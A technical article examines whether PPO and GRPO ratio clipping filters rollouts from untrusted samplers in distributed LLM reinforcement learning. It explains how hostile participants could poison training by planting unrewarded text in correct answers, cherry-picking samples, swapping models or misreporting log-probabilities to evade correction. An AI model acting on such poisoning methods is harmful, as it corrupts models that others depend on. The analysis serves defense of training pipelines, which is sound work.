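# Importance-ratio clipping in PPO and GRPO as a filter for rollouts the policy did not generate

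## Policy optimization on rollouts from machines the trainer does not control

Developers use two reinforcement learning algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), to train large language models after pretraining. The model answers prompts, a program or a second model scores the answers, and the algorithm changes the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Both algorithms limit each change by clipping a ratio of two probabilities, and many versions add a penalty for moving too far from an earlier model. In the original designs, the model learns from its own recent answers. Large training runs now often use answers from copies of the model with older weights, from different hardware, from other models, and in some projects from strangers' computers. Developers who run such systems have reason to know what the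 clipped ratio and the penalty do to these answers, because an answer can score well and still contain text they don't want the model to learn.

### Tokens, log-probabilities and one training step

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it and repeats. The model's policy is the set of distributions its weights define. A rollout, also called a completion or trajectory, is one complete answer to a prompt.

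Programs work with the natural logarithms of these probabilities because the product of thousands of small numbers becomes too small for a computer to represent. A token's log-probability is 0 if its probability is 1, −0.69 if it is 0.5, and −6.9 if it is 0.001. The log-probability of a whole rollout is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

A model can compute log-probabilities for any text, including text it did not generate, such as a newspaper paragraph. Lambert gives the code in *Lecture 4* of a course on post-training. The program feeds the finished token sequence through the network in one pass, reads the distribution at each position, and picks out the entry for the token that comes next in the sequence.

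Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning* describes a training step as a loop of generating, scoring and updating. When separate machines share the work, the trainer, a trusted machine or cluster that holds the weights, publishes the latest version. Samplers download those weights, generate rollouts for a set of prompts and send them back. A checker gives each rollout a reward, for example 1 if the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. The trainer then computes a loss from the rollouts and rewards, adjusts the weights to reduce it, and publishes the new weights.

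Separating generation from training makes economic sense because generation often takes more than 90% of a run's time, according to Miahi (2026) in *RL Post-Training on Macs*, and samplers never need to exchange data with one another. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on rollouts from untrusted machines volunteered by their owners, while a trusted cluster made the updates. In each round the samplers returned 16 answers to each of 256 prompts, and the trainer used these 4,096 rollouts in eight updates of 512. Templar Research's *grail-v0* divides the work similarly among "miners" that generate rollouts, validators that check them and a central trainer.

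### The group advantage

A reward of 1 means more on a hard problem than on one that the model always solves. GRPO therefore compares each rollout with the other rollouts for the same prompt. If a group holds G rollouts, and rollout i has reward R_i, its advantage is

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose that a sampler returns 12 answers to one problem, 3 of them correct with reward 1 and 9 wrong with reward 0. The mean is 0.25. The correct answers lie 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below it, so the variance is (3 × 0.5625 + 9 × 0.0625) / 12 = 0.1875 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. (Software can differ slightly here. The standard-deviation function in Lambert's sample code divides by 11 instead of 12 by default, which turns 1.73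 into 1.66.)

With rewards of 0 and 1, a correct answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), where p is the share of the group that is correct. A single correct answer in a group of 12 gets 3.32, almost twice the 1.73 that each correct answer gets when there are three. If all 12 are right or all 12 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no gradient through this term. Jaghouar and colleagues kept requesting rollouts until they had a full batch with non-zero advantages.

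In the standard form of GRPO, every token of a rollout receives the same advantage. The checker scores the finished answer, so the trainer has no record of which step earned the score. In the example above, every token in a correct 400-token answer has an advantage of 1.73, including those in the decisive equation, the word "therefore", and any irrelevant sentence. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025), a paper on attacks against shared GRPO training, traces the method's weakness to this shared value. PPO trains a second network, the value function, to estimate a separate advantage for each token, and the original GRPO paper also describes rewards for individual reasoning steps. Both approaches are finer-grained, but neither amounts to a judgment on every word.

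### The PPO and GRPO objectives

The simplest policy-gradient method multiplies each token's log-probability by its advantage and adjusts the weights to increase the total. This makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Reusing a batch of rollouts for several updates causes problems because, after the first update, the model differs slightly from the one that produced the data. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski et al., 2017) reports that repeated updates on the same batch often damage the policy.

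PPO was their remedy. At the start of an optimization step the trainer freezes a copy of its own policy, the old policy π_old. (In practice it only has to save that policy's log-probabilities for the tokens in the batch.) As the weights change, it compares the current policy π with the frozen one, token by token:

ρ = π(token | context) / π_old(token | context)

The context is the prompt plus all earlier tokens of the rollout. This quantity is the update ratio, and it measures how far the trainer has moved during the step. It is exactly 1 before the first update. If training then raises a token's probability from 0.10 to 0.13, ρ becomes 1.3. PPO maximizes the average over tokens of

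min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where A is the advantage and ε the clip range. The clip function returns ρ itself when ρ lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise returns the nearer of those two limits. A common choice is ε = 0.2, which puts the limits at 0.8 and 1.2.

Suppose the token whose ratio has reached 1.3 has an advantage of 1.73. The first term in the minimum is 1.3 × 1.73 = 2.25, and the second, clipped term is 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08. The minimum is therefore 2.08, and it stays there if the token's probability rises further. Because the objective is flat at that point, the token's gradient is zero and the token stops contributing to the update.

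Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. With ε = 0.2, the average score was 0.82. Without clipping or any penalty, it was −0.39, because training on one task left the policy much worse than random. They used clipping to limit the size of updates. They did not need it to handle data from other sources, since the old policy generates all the data in their algorithm.

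GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps the clipped ratio, drops the value function in favor of the group advantage, and places the penalty directly in the objective. For each token of rollout i, the trainer maximizes

min( ρA_i, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

and takes the average first over the tokens of each rollout and then over the G rollouts of the group. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen earlier model, often the one from which reinforcement learning began, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence at each token as u − log u − 1, where u is the token's probability under π_ref divided by its probability under π. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities agree and positive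 otherwise. PPO for language models usually has a similar penalty, but subtracts it from the reward before computing advantages.

### Importance weighting

The update ratio resembles importance weighting, an older statistical tool, and much of the confusion about what the ratio can do comes from this resemblance. Importance weighting estimates an average under one distribution using samples from another. Suppose we have samples from a distribution q and want the average of some quantity f under π. That average is the sum of π(y) f(y) over all outcomes y. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(y) gives the sum of q(y) × [π(y)/q(y)] × f(y), which is the average of (π/q) f under q.

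In a two-token example, the policy π gives token X a probability of 0.9 and token Y a probability of 0.1, while the sampler q draws each half the time. Half the samples are Y, and each has a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the estimated probability of Y under π is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which is correct. The denominator has to be the probability under the distribution that drew the samples. If someone computes it from π instead, every weight is 1 and the estimate is 0.5, which is five times too high, and the error doesn't show up in the calculation. q must also give some probability to everything π can produce, because no weight can make up for an outcome that never appears.

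In reinforcement learning, the standard correction for rollouts from older weights is to multiply each token's term by the trainer's probability for that token divided by the probability the sampler recorded when drawing it (Shen, Hu and colleagues, *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL*, 2026). This fraction, π/q, is the sampler ratio, where q now stands for the distribution the sampler actually drew from. PPO's update ratio makes the same correction if the old policy generated the rollouts, because π_old and q are then the same distribution. The PPO and GRPO papers both assume that the old policy generated the rollouts.

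### How a rollout can be foreign

A foreign rollout is any rollout that did not come from the trainer's current policy. Many are harmless, and some are there by design.

Samplers most often differ from the policy being trained because their weights are out of date. In an asynchronous system, they keep generating while the trainer updates, so their weights are always somewhat behind. Jaghouar and colleagues needed 14 minutes on average to send 62 gigabytes of new weights to their samplers, and trained on rollouts from weights two or more steps old. In their earlier trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the reward curve was about the same with delays of up to four steps as with no delay. Shen and colleagues report runs with a lag of 2 and 8 versions on mathematics and 64 versions on tasks that involve tools.

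Even with identical weights, a sampler and a trainer can give the same token different log-probabilities. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch*, explain that this training-inference mismatch can arise because samplers generate one token at a time with software built for speed, while trainers process whole batches of finished text. The mismatch grows when the hardware or the numerical precision differs. Miahi had 14 Macs in four countries generate rollouts with 8-bit weights for a trainer that ran in 16-bit precision on an NVIDIA chip. To isolate the mismatch, Miahi froze the weights and compared the trainer's probability with the sampler's on about 3.2 million tokens. The ratio fell outside the band from 0.8 to 1.2 for 6.5% of tokens. Even in a conventional setup, with generation and training on the same chip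 in the same precision, the ratio fell outside that band for 3.1% of tokens. Any filter therefore has to allow for honest rollouts that contain many tokens with ratios beyond the usual clip range.

A rollout may also come from a different model. *Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which every participant trains its own model and shares rollouts as plain text. The receiver computes token probabilities as if its own model had produced the text, "regardless of how unlikely" that is. In a test with eight small models, a mix of four local and four outside rollouts raised the total reward over the run by 94% compared with training on local rollouts alone. Two local and six outside gave a smaller gain and made training less stable. Rollouts from other models can therefore be useful, and filtering out all of them would lose that benefit. Substitution is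 a problem, however, when a sampler is supposed to run the trainer's model but secretly runs a smaller one that needs less compute. Jaghouar and colleagues checked for this.

Selection is harder to spot. Someone running a sampler can use exactly the right model, draw many answers and send back only the ones they prefer. Every token is then a genuine draw from the policy, but the submitted answers are not a fair sample. If a habit appears in 1% of a model's answers, someone who draws 80 has a 55% chance of finding at least one with the habit to submit. Jaghouar and colleagues prevented one form of selection by computing each sampler's prompts from a fixed seed, so that nobody could choose the easy problems.

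Finally, a person can write the rollout by hand or edit one that a model wrote. Amico and colleagues mention in passing that humans could serve as generators in their network. This is the most direct way for a hostile participant to insert content, since the checker in a mathematics task tests only the format and the final answer. Blagoev and colleagues added a phrase of their own to the reasoning in correct solutions without changing the reward. A poisoned completion is a rollout that earns full reward while carrying content its sender wants the model to learn.

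A reader of this list may well expect the PPO and GRPO losses to handle the worst cases unaided. Planted text should contain tokens to which the current policy gives almost no probability, so their ratios should be extreme and the loss should clip them. For example, if π gives a token a probability of 0.0001 and the person who typed it was certain to type it (a probability of 1), the ratio would be 0.0001, far below the lower clip limit of 0.8.

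## Finding which two policies the ratio compares

The ratio of 0.0001 in that example is a sampler ratio, because its denominator is the probability that the typist produced the token. PPO and GRPO clip the update ratio, whose denominator is the token's probability under π_old. The two ratios are equal if the old policy generated the rollouts but differ for foreign rollouts, so whoever writes the trainer has to decide which probability goes in the denominator.

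A simple identity connects the two ratios:

π/q = (π/π_old) × (π_old/q)

*Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025) treats the factors on the right as two separate drifts. (verl is an open-source library for reinforcement learning on language models.) The factor π_old/q is the gap between sampler and trainer before training on the batch begins. The update ratio, π/π_old, is how far the trainer has moved since then. Suppose a person types a token with certainty (q = 1). The trainer gives it a probability of 0.0001 at the start of the step, and a few updates raise this to 0.00011. The update ratio is then 1.1, which is inside the clip range, while the sampler ratio, π/q, is 0.00011. Because the update ratio doesn't depend on q, a loss that clips only that ratio can't filter tokens by where they came from.

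### Recomputing the old policy's probabilities

A trainer that receives only text has to compute the log-probabilities under π_old itself. Before the first update on a batch, it runs each submitted rollout through its network and stores the log-probability of every token. The ratio's denominator comes from these stored values, which stay fixed while the trainer updates its weights on that batch.

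Suppose someone's correct solution to an algebra problem includes the sentence "Penguins make excellent accountants." The probabilities in this table are invented, but a real model's could look similar.

| Token | Recomputed probability (π_old) | Update ratio at the first update | Sampler ratio if the writer was certain (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penguins | 0.000002 | 1 | 0.000002 |
| make | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
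| excellent | 0.003 | 1 | 0.003 |
| accountants | 0.00005 | 1 | 0.00005 |
| . | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |

The current policy would write this sentence at that point about once in 800 trillion attempts. Every token still has an update ratio of exactly 1, because the trainer calculates the numerator and denominator with the same weights. Clipping acts only on ratios outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2, so it doesn't affect any of the five tokens.

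The gradient of ρA is ρA times the gradient of log π. At ρ = 1 this is A times the gradient of log π, which is what the simplest policy-gradient method uses. If the solution has an advantage of 1.73, the first update trains on the penguin sentence with a weight of 1.73, the same weight as the equations.

Jaghouar and colleagues recomputed log-probabilities in this way for INTELLECT-2 because the ones from their samplers, which ran the fast text-generation program vLLM, were numerically unstable. They did this on the training cluster, using the policy at the start of the optimization step. As a result, they write, asynchronous generation is "transparent to the trainer". Given the same text and reward, the loss is identical whether the rollout came from the latest weights, weights two steps old, or a person.

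Clipping could have little effect under their batch schedule. Each round had eight updates, each with its own minibatch of 512 rollouts, so the trainer used every rollout once. At the first update, the weights had not yet changed, so every ratio was 1 and clipping could not remove anything. After that, clipping could remove a token only if earlier updates, which had trained on other rollouts, had already moved its probability by more than 20% in the direction its advantage favored. An extra limit, described in the next section, also allowed clipping to remove a token with a negative advantage if those updates had raised its probability to more than four times its starting value.

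If copies of a planted sentence are spread over several minibatches, the early copies raise the sentence's probability, and the loss may then clip some of the later ones. By then, though, the model has begun to learn the sentence.

Jaghouar and colleagues read the share of clipped tokens as a sign of how stable training was. In their larger models, it rose steadily along with the size of the gradients. They explain that it tracks how much the model's logits, the raw scores that become probabilities, differ between consecutive optimizer steps. A rise therefore indicates that the model is changing more per step, regardless of where the rollouts came from.

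This design is common. Jaghouar and colleagues modeled theirs on verl, and Li's *Rollout Correction* (2025), the practical guide to that library, warns that many trainers for language models wrongly assume that π_old generated the data. Li's concern is statistical, because the training-inference mismatch means this error can make training collapse even if every sampler is honest. The same mistaken assumption is also why the loss can't detect planted text.

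### Swarms of different models

Recomputation lets a model train on another model's answers. In SAPO, the rollout-sharing system of Amico and colleagues, each node broadcasts a question, its correct answer, the text of its rollouts and instructions for checking them, but not token probabilities. Amico and colleagues do not write out the ratio for these shared rollouts, but without the sender's probabilities, the receiver can only use its own policy in the denominator. The penguin sentence would therefore start at a ratio of 1 here too. Sending the probabilities might not help much, since models with different vocabularies can split the same text into different tokens.

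Nothing else in their experiments depended on how probable a text was. They clipped the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.28 and set the weight of the KL penalty to zero. Each node discarded shared rollouts with zero advantage and chose at random from the rest.

Their results suggest that habits do spread between models this way. They dropped their separate reward for correct formatting because the right format spread through the swarm almost immediately once nodes trained on one another's answers. The checkers needed that format to read an answer, so it was still rewarded indirectly, and the result is not evidence that unrewarded habits spread as fast. Training was unstable when six of every eight rollouts came from other nodes, which Amico and colleagues attribute partly to stronger models learning from the poor answers of weaker ones. All eight models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion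 parameters, so the shared text was probably more like each model's own output than it would be in an open swarm.

### One update per batch

If the trainer makes only one update on each batch, the ratio stays at 1 because there are no later minibatches. This is the default in TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for post-training. TRL's documentation page *GRPO Trainer* writes the ratio as π/c, where c is a copy of π that the software treats as a constant. This expression always equals 1, but its gradient is (∇π)/c, which equals ∇log π because c equals π.

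Two settings produce this behavior. `num_iterations` is 1 by default, so the trainer goes through each batch once. `steps_per_generation` equals `gradient_accumulation_steps` by default, so the trainer adds up the gradients from the whole batch before it changes any weights. With both settings at their defaults, clipping never has any effect. Someone auditing a run could easily conclude that clipping is active, because the configuration still contains `epsilon`, the clip range, with its usual default of 0.2.

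Changing the type of ratio makes no difference either. GSPO, a variant of GRPO, uses one ratio for a whole answer instead of one per token. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, GSPO has an effect only if `steps_per_generation` exceeds `gradient_accumulation_steps` or `num_iterations` exceeds 1. With four steps per generation and no gradient accumulation, TRL would make four updates per batch. As in INTELLECT-2, the ratio would be exactly 1 for the first quarter of the batch and close to 1 for most tokens after that.

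### Putting the sampler's reported probabilities in the denominator

Generation software can record each token's log-probability as it samples, and a sampler can send these values with the text. If the trainer uses them for the denominator, it saves a pass through the network and the clipped ratio becomes π/q, which is the sampler ratio if the reported values are correct. verl calls this bypass mode. Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) explains that the ratio in AsyncGRPO, a separate TRL trainer, also compares the trainer's log-probabilities with those from vLLM.

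Here the ratios for the penguin sentence no longer start at 1. If its author truthfully reports a probability of 1 for each token, the ratios are those in the last column of the table, all below 0.8. (The effect of such low ratios on the loss depends on the sign of the advantage, which the next section covers.) But the author chooses what to report, and anyone who has downloaded the trainer's weights can compute the trainer's probabilities for the sentence and send those instead, which brings every ratio back to about 1.

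*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares recomputation and bypass using samplers that ran the policy being trained. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on mathematics with GRPO. In one run, a purpose-built generator produced log-probabilities bitwise identical to the trainer's, and the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM, neither choice of denominator repaired the mismatch. Under recomputation, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, recovered somewhat, and ended near zero. Under bypass, it fell to roughly 0.4 but did not collapse completely.

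They also estimated a KL divergence from the clipped ratio itself, for instance by averaging −log ρ over tokens. Under bypass, this estimate rose noticeably. Under recomputation, it stayed close to the mismatch-free run's value for the first 700 steps, although the reward was already falling. This is expected if a recomputed ratio carries no information about the generator. An operator watching only this estimate would have had no warning of a mismatch serious enough to ruin the run.

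### Clipping with one ratio and correcting with another

The same loss can contain both ratios. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021) pointed out in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* that π_old serves two unrelated purposes in PPO. It corrects for the data having come from another policy, which requires π_old to be the policy that generated the data. It also gives the current policy a recent point to stay close to, and any recent policy can serve as that point.

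They separate the two jobs by rewriting the clipped objective with 1/π_old moved to the front:

(1/π_old) × min( πA, clip(π, (1 − ε)π_old, (1 + ε)π_old) A )

The π_old at the front does the correcting, so they replace it with the sampler distribution q. The other two occurrences set the clip limits and stay as they are. Dividing and multiplying by π_old then gives the objective of decoupled PPO:

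(π_old/q) × min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where ρ is still the update ratio π/π_old. The factor in front is constant during the step. For the token "Penguins" and an honest report of q = 1, ρ starts at 1 and the loss does not clip it, but the factor in front is 0.000002 and reduces the token's push to almost nothing. In decoupled PPO, then, it is the correction that mutes foreign text. Clipping behaves just as it does under plain recomputation.

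Hilton and colleagues tested this on 16 video games by delaying training on each batch of experience by a set number of iterations. Using the recent policy in both roles, as recomputation does, made training highly unstable after even a short delay. Using the policy that generated the data in both roles, as bypass does, made learning slower than necessary for short delays, but the extra stability helped when the data was very old. The decoupled version lost little performance until the delay reached about 8 iterations, or more than 500,000 steps of play.

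These results seem to conflict with INTELLECT-2, where recomputation worked without trouble on rollouts several steps old. The most likely explanation is that language-model trainers change their policy much less from one step to the next. INTELLECT-2 used a learning rate of 0.0000003, so weights two steps old would still give nearly the same probabilities. If so, its success is evidence that slightly stale rollouts are harmless under recomputation, but it is weak evidence about text from a very different source.

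NVIDIA's NeMo RL library uses the decoupled form for asynchronous training. Its *Train with Async GRPO* lists the setting `use_importance_sampling_correction: true` as required for convergence. Without this setting, the ratio's denominator uses probabilities that "were never actually used to generate the trajectories".

verl's documentation uses the name "decoupled mode" whether or not the loss includes the correction factor π_old/q. In this mode, which is the default, `bypass_mode` is false and the trainer recomputes π_old. A separate setting, `rollout_is`, controls the correction. If it is "token" or "sequence", verl multiplies the loss by π_old/q, capped at 2 by default. If it is null, verl recomputes π_old but applies no correction. The correction also needs `calculate_log_probs: true`, so that the generator records its probabilities.

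TRL applies a similar correction when vLLM generates the answers, which is not the default. The clipped ratio stays at 1, and a separate weight compares the trainer with vLLM. According to the documentation as of mid-2026, TRL computes this weight for the whole answer and drops the answer from the update if the weight exceeds 3. Developers can also bring in outside rollouts through the experimental `rollout_func` option, but they must supply a log-probability for each token. All these corrections depend on q, so they can be wrong if an untrusted sampler misreports it.

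### Reading the arrangement from the logs

Configuration files don't always show which policies the ratio compares, and defaults change between versions. A more direct test is to record the ratio that enters the clip function for every token in the first minibatch of a step, before any update. If the trainer recomputes π_old, the mean ratio will be 1 and the clip fraction, the share of tokens that the loss clips, will be 0. If both numbers stay the same when the minibatch is run again with the rollouts replaced by a newspaper paragraph or the penguin sentence, that confirms the recomputation.

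The mean ratio alone cannot show whether a trainer is using recomputation or bypass mode. For tokens that a sampler really drew from q, the expected value of π/q is the sum of q × (π/q) over all possible tokens, which is the sum of π, or 1. A trainer in bypass mode with honest samplers will therefore also have a mean close to 1. The two modes differ in spread, because every ratio is 1 under recomputation, while under bypass some are well above 1 and some well below. Under bypass, it would be ordinary for a few percent of tokens to fall outside the clip range, as in Miahi's single-chip measurement.

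| Arrangement | verl settings | TRL settings | Clipped ratio before the first update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation, several updates | `bypass_mode: false`, `rollout_is: null` | `num_iterations` above 1, or `steps_per_generation` above `gradient_accumulation_steps`; no vLLM correction | All 1; spreads out in later minibatches |
| Recomputation, one update | As above, with one update per batch | Defaults | All 1, and never anything else |
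| Reported probabilities in the denominator | `bypass_mode: true`, `loss_type: ppo_clip` | AsyncGRPO | Spread around 1 if samplers are honest |
| Decoupled PPO | `bypass_mode: false`, `rollout_is: token` or `sequence` | vLLM correction on | All 1; the separate correction weights vary |

Many logs average the clip fraction over all the updates in a step, which hides the zero from the first minibatch, so the test may require printing the value for each update. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, slightly changes the probabilities of the same text on each pass and can move a recomputed ratio away from 1. TRL logs the clip fraction under names that begin with `clip_ratio/`. The similarly named `completions/clipped_ratio` is the share of answers that reached the length limit, which is unrelated to PPO clipping.

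verl has separate measurements of the gap between sampler and trainer under `rollout_corr/`, including a KL divergence and the mean and maximum of the correction weights. An operator can log these without applying a correction by leaving `rollout_is` and the rejection setting `rollout_rs` at null while supplying the sampler's log-probabilities. Li suggests starting this way to see how large the gap is.

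### Clipping caused by rounding

Arithmetic can cause a clip fraction well above zero at the start of a run, even when the sampler is using the right model and nobody is submitting text from elsewhere. Hugging Face traced one such case to arithmetic in April 2026. Its engineers were testing AsyncGRPO on a very easy task, in which a small Qwen3 model earns more reward for shorter answers. The best policy is to stop immediately, and a working trainer should find it within a few steps, but theirs made almost no progress in 100 steps.

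The trainer was computing in 32-bit precision, while vLLM used bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only 8 significant binary digits. To see what this did to the ratio, the engineers ran an extra bfloat16 pass through the trainer's current weights at each step. This let them split the logarithm of the ratio into α, the change in the policy since generation as measured in bfloat16, and β, the difference that precision alone makes:

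log ρ = α + β

When training has not changed a token's probability, α = 0. If rounding gives that token a β of 0.25, its ratio is e^0.25 = 1.28, which is above the limit of 1.2. If the token also has a positive advantage, the loss removes its gradient, as though training had raised its probability by 28%. Hugging Face calls this phantom clipping. At the third step, when the policy had barely moved, the loss clipped 13.5% of tokens, compared with 1.0% in a run with matched precision. At the fifth step, rounding alone had pushed 17.2% of tokens out of the clip range, while policy change accounted for only 0.4%.

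The engineers then showed that clipping had stopped the learning. They left the rounding error in the ratio but raised the clip range ε from 0.2 to 10, so that practically no token could reach the limit, and the model learned about as well as with matched precision. It also learned when they kept the clip range at 0.2 and computed the ratio from the bfloat16 pass instead. The failure depended on the low learning rate, because at ten times that rate the mismatched run succeeded without any of these changes.

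The size of β depends heavily on how probable a token is. Rare tokens had gaps about 50 times as large as common ones. This makes the ratio harder to use as a detector, because text the policy did not generate also stands out by its rare tokens, and the policy's own sampler can produce a similar ratio when it happens to draw an unlikely token.

Hugging Face recommends running the trainer and the generator in the same precision, ideally 16-bit floating point (FP16), which keeps more digits than bfloat16. Recomputing π_old also removes β from the ratio, because the numerator and denominator then go through the same arithmetic and the rounding cancels. But this removes the sampler's probability too, so a trainer that avoids phantom clipping this way needs a separate comparison with the sampler to detect text the policy did not generate.

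## What clipping does to a token the policy would not have written

Whether the loss clips a token depends on the token's ratio and the sign of its rollout's advantage. A poisoned completion earns full reward, so its tokens have a positive advantage unless every answer in its group is correct.

### The four cases

For each token, the trainer maximizes the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A. If the clipped term is smaller, the token has no gradient because that term is constant. Otherwise, the gradient is ρA times the gradient of log π, as it would be without clipping.

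We can therefore find the gradient by comparing two numbers. The table shows this comparison for ε = 0.2 and the advantages from the earlier group of 12 answers, which are 1.73 for a correct answer and −0.58 for a wrong one.

| Advantage | Ratio ρ | ρA | Clipped term | Minimum | Weight on the gradient of log π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 1.5 | 2.60 | 2.08 | Clipped term | 0 |
| 1.73 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.38 | ρA | 0.87 |
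| −0.58 | 1.5 | −0.87 | −0.70 | ρA | −0.87 |
| −0.58 | 0.5 | −0.29 | −0.46 | Clipped term | 0 |

Clipping removes a token's gradient only when the ratio is high and the advantage positive, or when the ratio is low and the advantage negative. If ρ is the update ratio, these are the tokens whose probability training has already moved by more than 20% in the direction the advantage favors. In the other two cases, training has moved the probability the wrong way, and the token keeps its gradient so that training can reverse the change. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He et al., 2019) reports that leaving out the minimum, which removes the gradient everywhere outside the range, performed extremely badly.

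Suppose a trainer divides by the sampler's reported probability. If the report is truthful, the token "Penguins" has a ratio of 0.000002. The solution is correct, so the advantage is positive, and the loss does not clip the token however small its ratio (second row of the table). The token still has almost no effect, because its weight is the ratio times the advantage, 0.000002 × 1.73, or about 0.0000035. This suppression comes entirely from the small ratio, which depends on dividing by the true probability with which the writer produced the token, so a false report removes it.

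The same token in a wrong answer would fall in the fourth row, and the loss would clip it. Clipping can therefore remove an unfamiliar token only from a rollout that scored badly.

In a high-scoring rollout, clipping removes tokens to which the policy assigns a sufficiently higher probability than the model that generated them did. Suppose another model gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.7. The ratio is 1.4, and with a positive advantage the loss clips it. If the policy instead gives the token 0.05, the ratio is 0.1, and the token stays in the loss with a tenth of the usual weight.

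### Rare tokens get the largest push

In trainers that recompute the denominator, every ratio starts at 1, so each token's weight is just its advantage. Tokens with the same advantage still get updates of different sizes, because the gradient of log π depends on the token's probability.

A language model's last layer gives each token a a logit z_a, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

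log π(a) = z_a − log Σ_b exp(z_b)

The derivative of log π(a) is 1 − π(a) with respect to the token's own logit and −π(b) with respect to the logit of any other token b. A token with a probability of 0.0001 therefore gets a push of 0.9999 times the advantage on its own logit, while a token with a probability of 0.9 gets 0.1 times the advantage. This makes sense because the model has little left to learn from a token it already predicts, but it also means the loss pushes hardest on the tokens the policy was least likely to write.

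The same pattern holds deeper in the network. In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) proved that one token's gradient at any layer lies between two limits, both proportional to 1 − π. The proof assumes that no layer stretches or shrinks its input without bound. They also measured gradients while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on logic puzzles with GRPO, and found that gradient size was roughly proportional to 1 − π.

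They also trained on only part of the tokens to see which ones drove the update. Training only on tokens with probabilities below 0.25 changed the model in nearly the same pattern as training on all of them. Tokens with probabilities above 0.75 changed more in that run, which excluded them, than in a run that trained on them alone. In a normal update, the low-probability tokens in effect determined what happened to the high-probability ones, and slightly fewer than half of the high-probability tokens with a positive advantage became more likely.

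The model sampled these rare tokens itself. A planted sentence can contain several rare tokens within a few words, so it may make up a much larger share of an update than of the text.

Yang and colleagues reduce the imbalance by multiplying each token's advantage by απ + (1 − α), where α is a setting between 0 and 1. Together with a second method that updates rare and common tokens separately, this improved a 3-billion-parameter model's puzzle results by 46.2% relative to ordinary GRPO. The multiplier uses no information from the sampler, so misreported probabilities can't change it. But it never falls below 1 − α, so with α = 0.5, "Penguins" would keep half its weight.

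### Clipping as a speed limit

A rare token stays rare after one small step, even if the step pushes hard on its logit. If we treat the logits as free parameters, a small step of size η changes log π by about ηA times the squared length of the gradient of log π. That squared length is about 1 or more for a token with probability 0.0001 and at most 0.02 for a token with probability 0.9. The rare token's probability therefore grows at least 50 times as fast in relative terms, but it starts so low that the absolute change is tiny.

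The update ratio measures relative change, so rare tokens reach the limit of 1.2 first. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the tokens that GRPO clipped typically had probabilities below 0.15. Common tokens may be unable to reach the limit at all, since a token with probability 0.9 would have to rise to 1.08.

Clipping can therefore limit how fast a planted token spreads. Suppose that each batch could raise a token's probability by a factor of at most 1.2, and that a sampler plants the token in every batch. To go from 0.0001 to 0.5, the probability has to grow by a factor of 5,000. The number of batches is

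ln 5000 / ln 1.2 = 8.517 / 0.1823 = 46.7

so the token needs at least 47 batches. "Penguins", which starts at 0.000002, would need 69. The other words in the sentence would not add to this, because each token has its own ratio and all of them can grow at once.

Forty-seven batches is short compared with the 500 in each run of the expert-answer experiments described below. The limit also resets with every batch, when the trainer freezes a new π_old, so it restricts the change per batch but not the total change over a run.

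With one update per batch, as in TRL's default settings, the ratio is always 1, so clipping does not limit how fast a planted token's probability can grow. That rate then depends only on the learning rate, the strength of the gradient and any penalty terms.

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned mathematics with GRPO. On rollouts from almost the current policy, low-probability tokens produced much larger gradients than high-probability ones. As the policy moved away from the one that had generated the data (π_old), clipping removed most of the low-probability tokens' contribution, and high-probability tokens came to dominate the updates. Clipping therefore slows learning on low-probability tokens considerably when a trainer makes many updates per batch, but hardly at all when the policy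 stays close to π_old.

### Why the limit leaks

The figure of 47 batches assumes that no token's ratio ever exceeds 1.2. Clipping does not guarantee this.

Clipping depends only on a token's ratio before an update. A token whose ratio is 1.19 still has its full gradient, and the next step may take the ratio to 1.5. In a trainer that uses each rollout once, each token contributes to only one update, and the size of that update does not depend on the resulting ratio.

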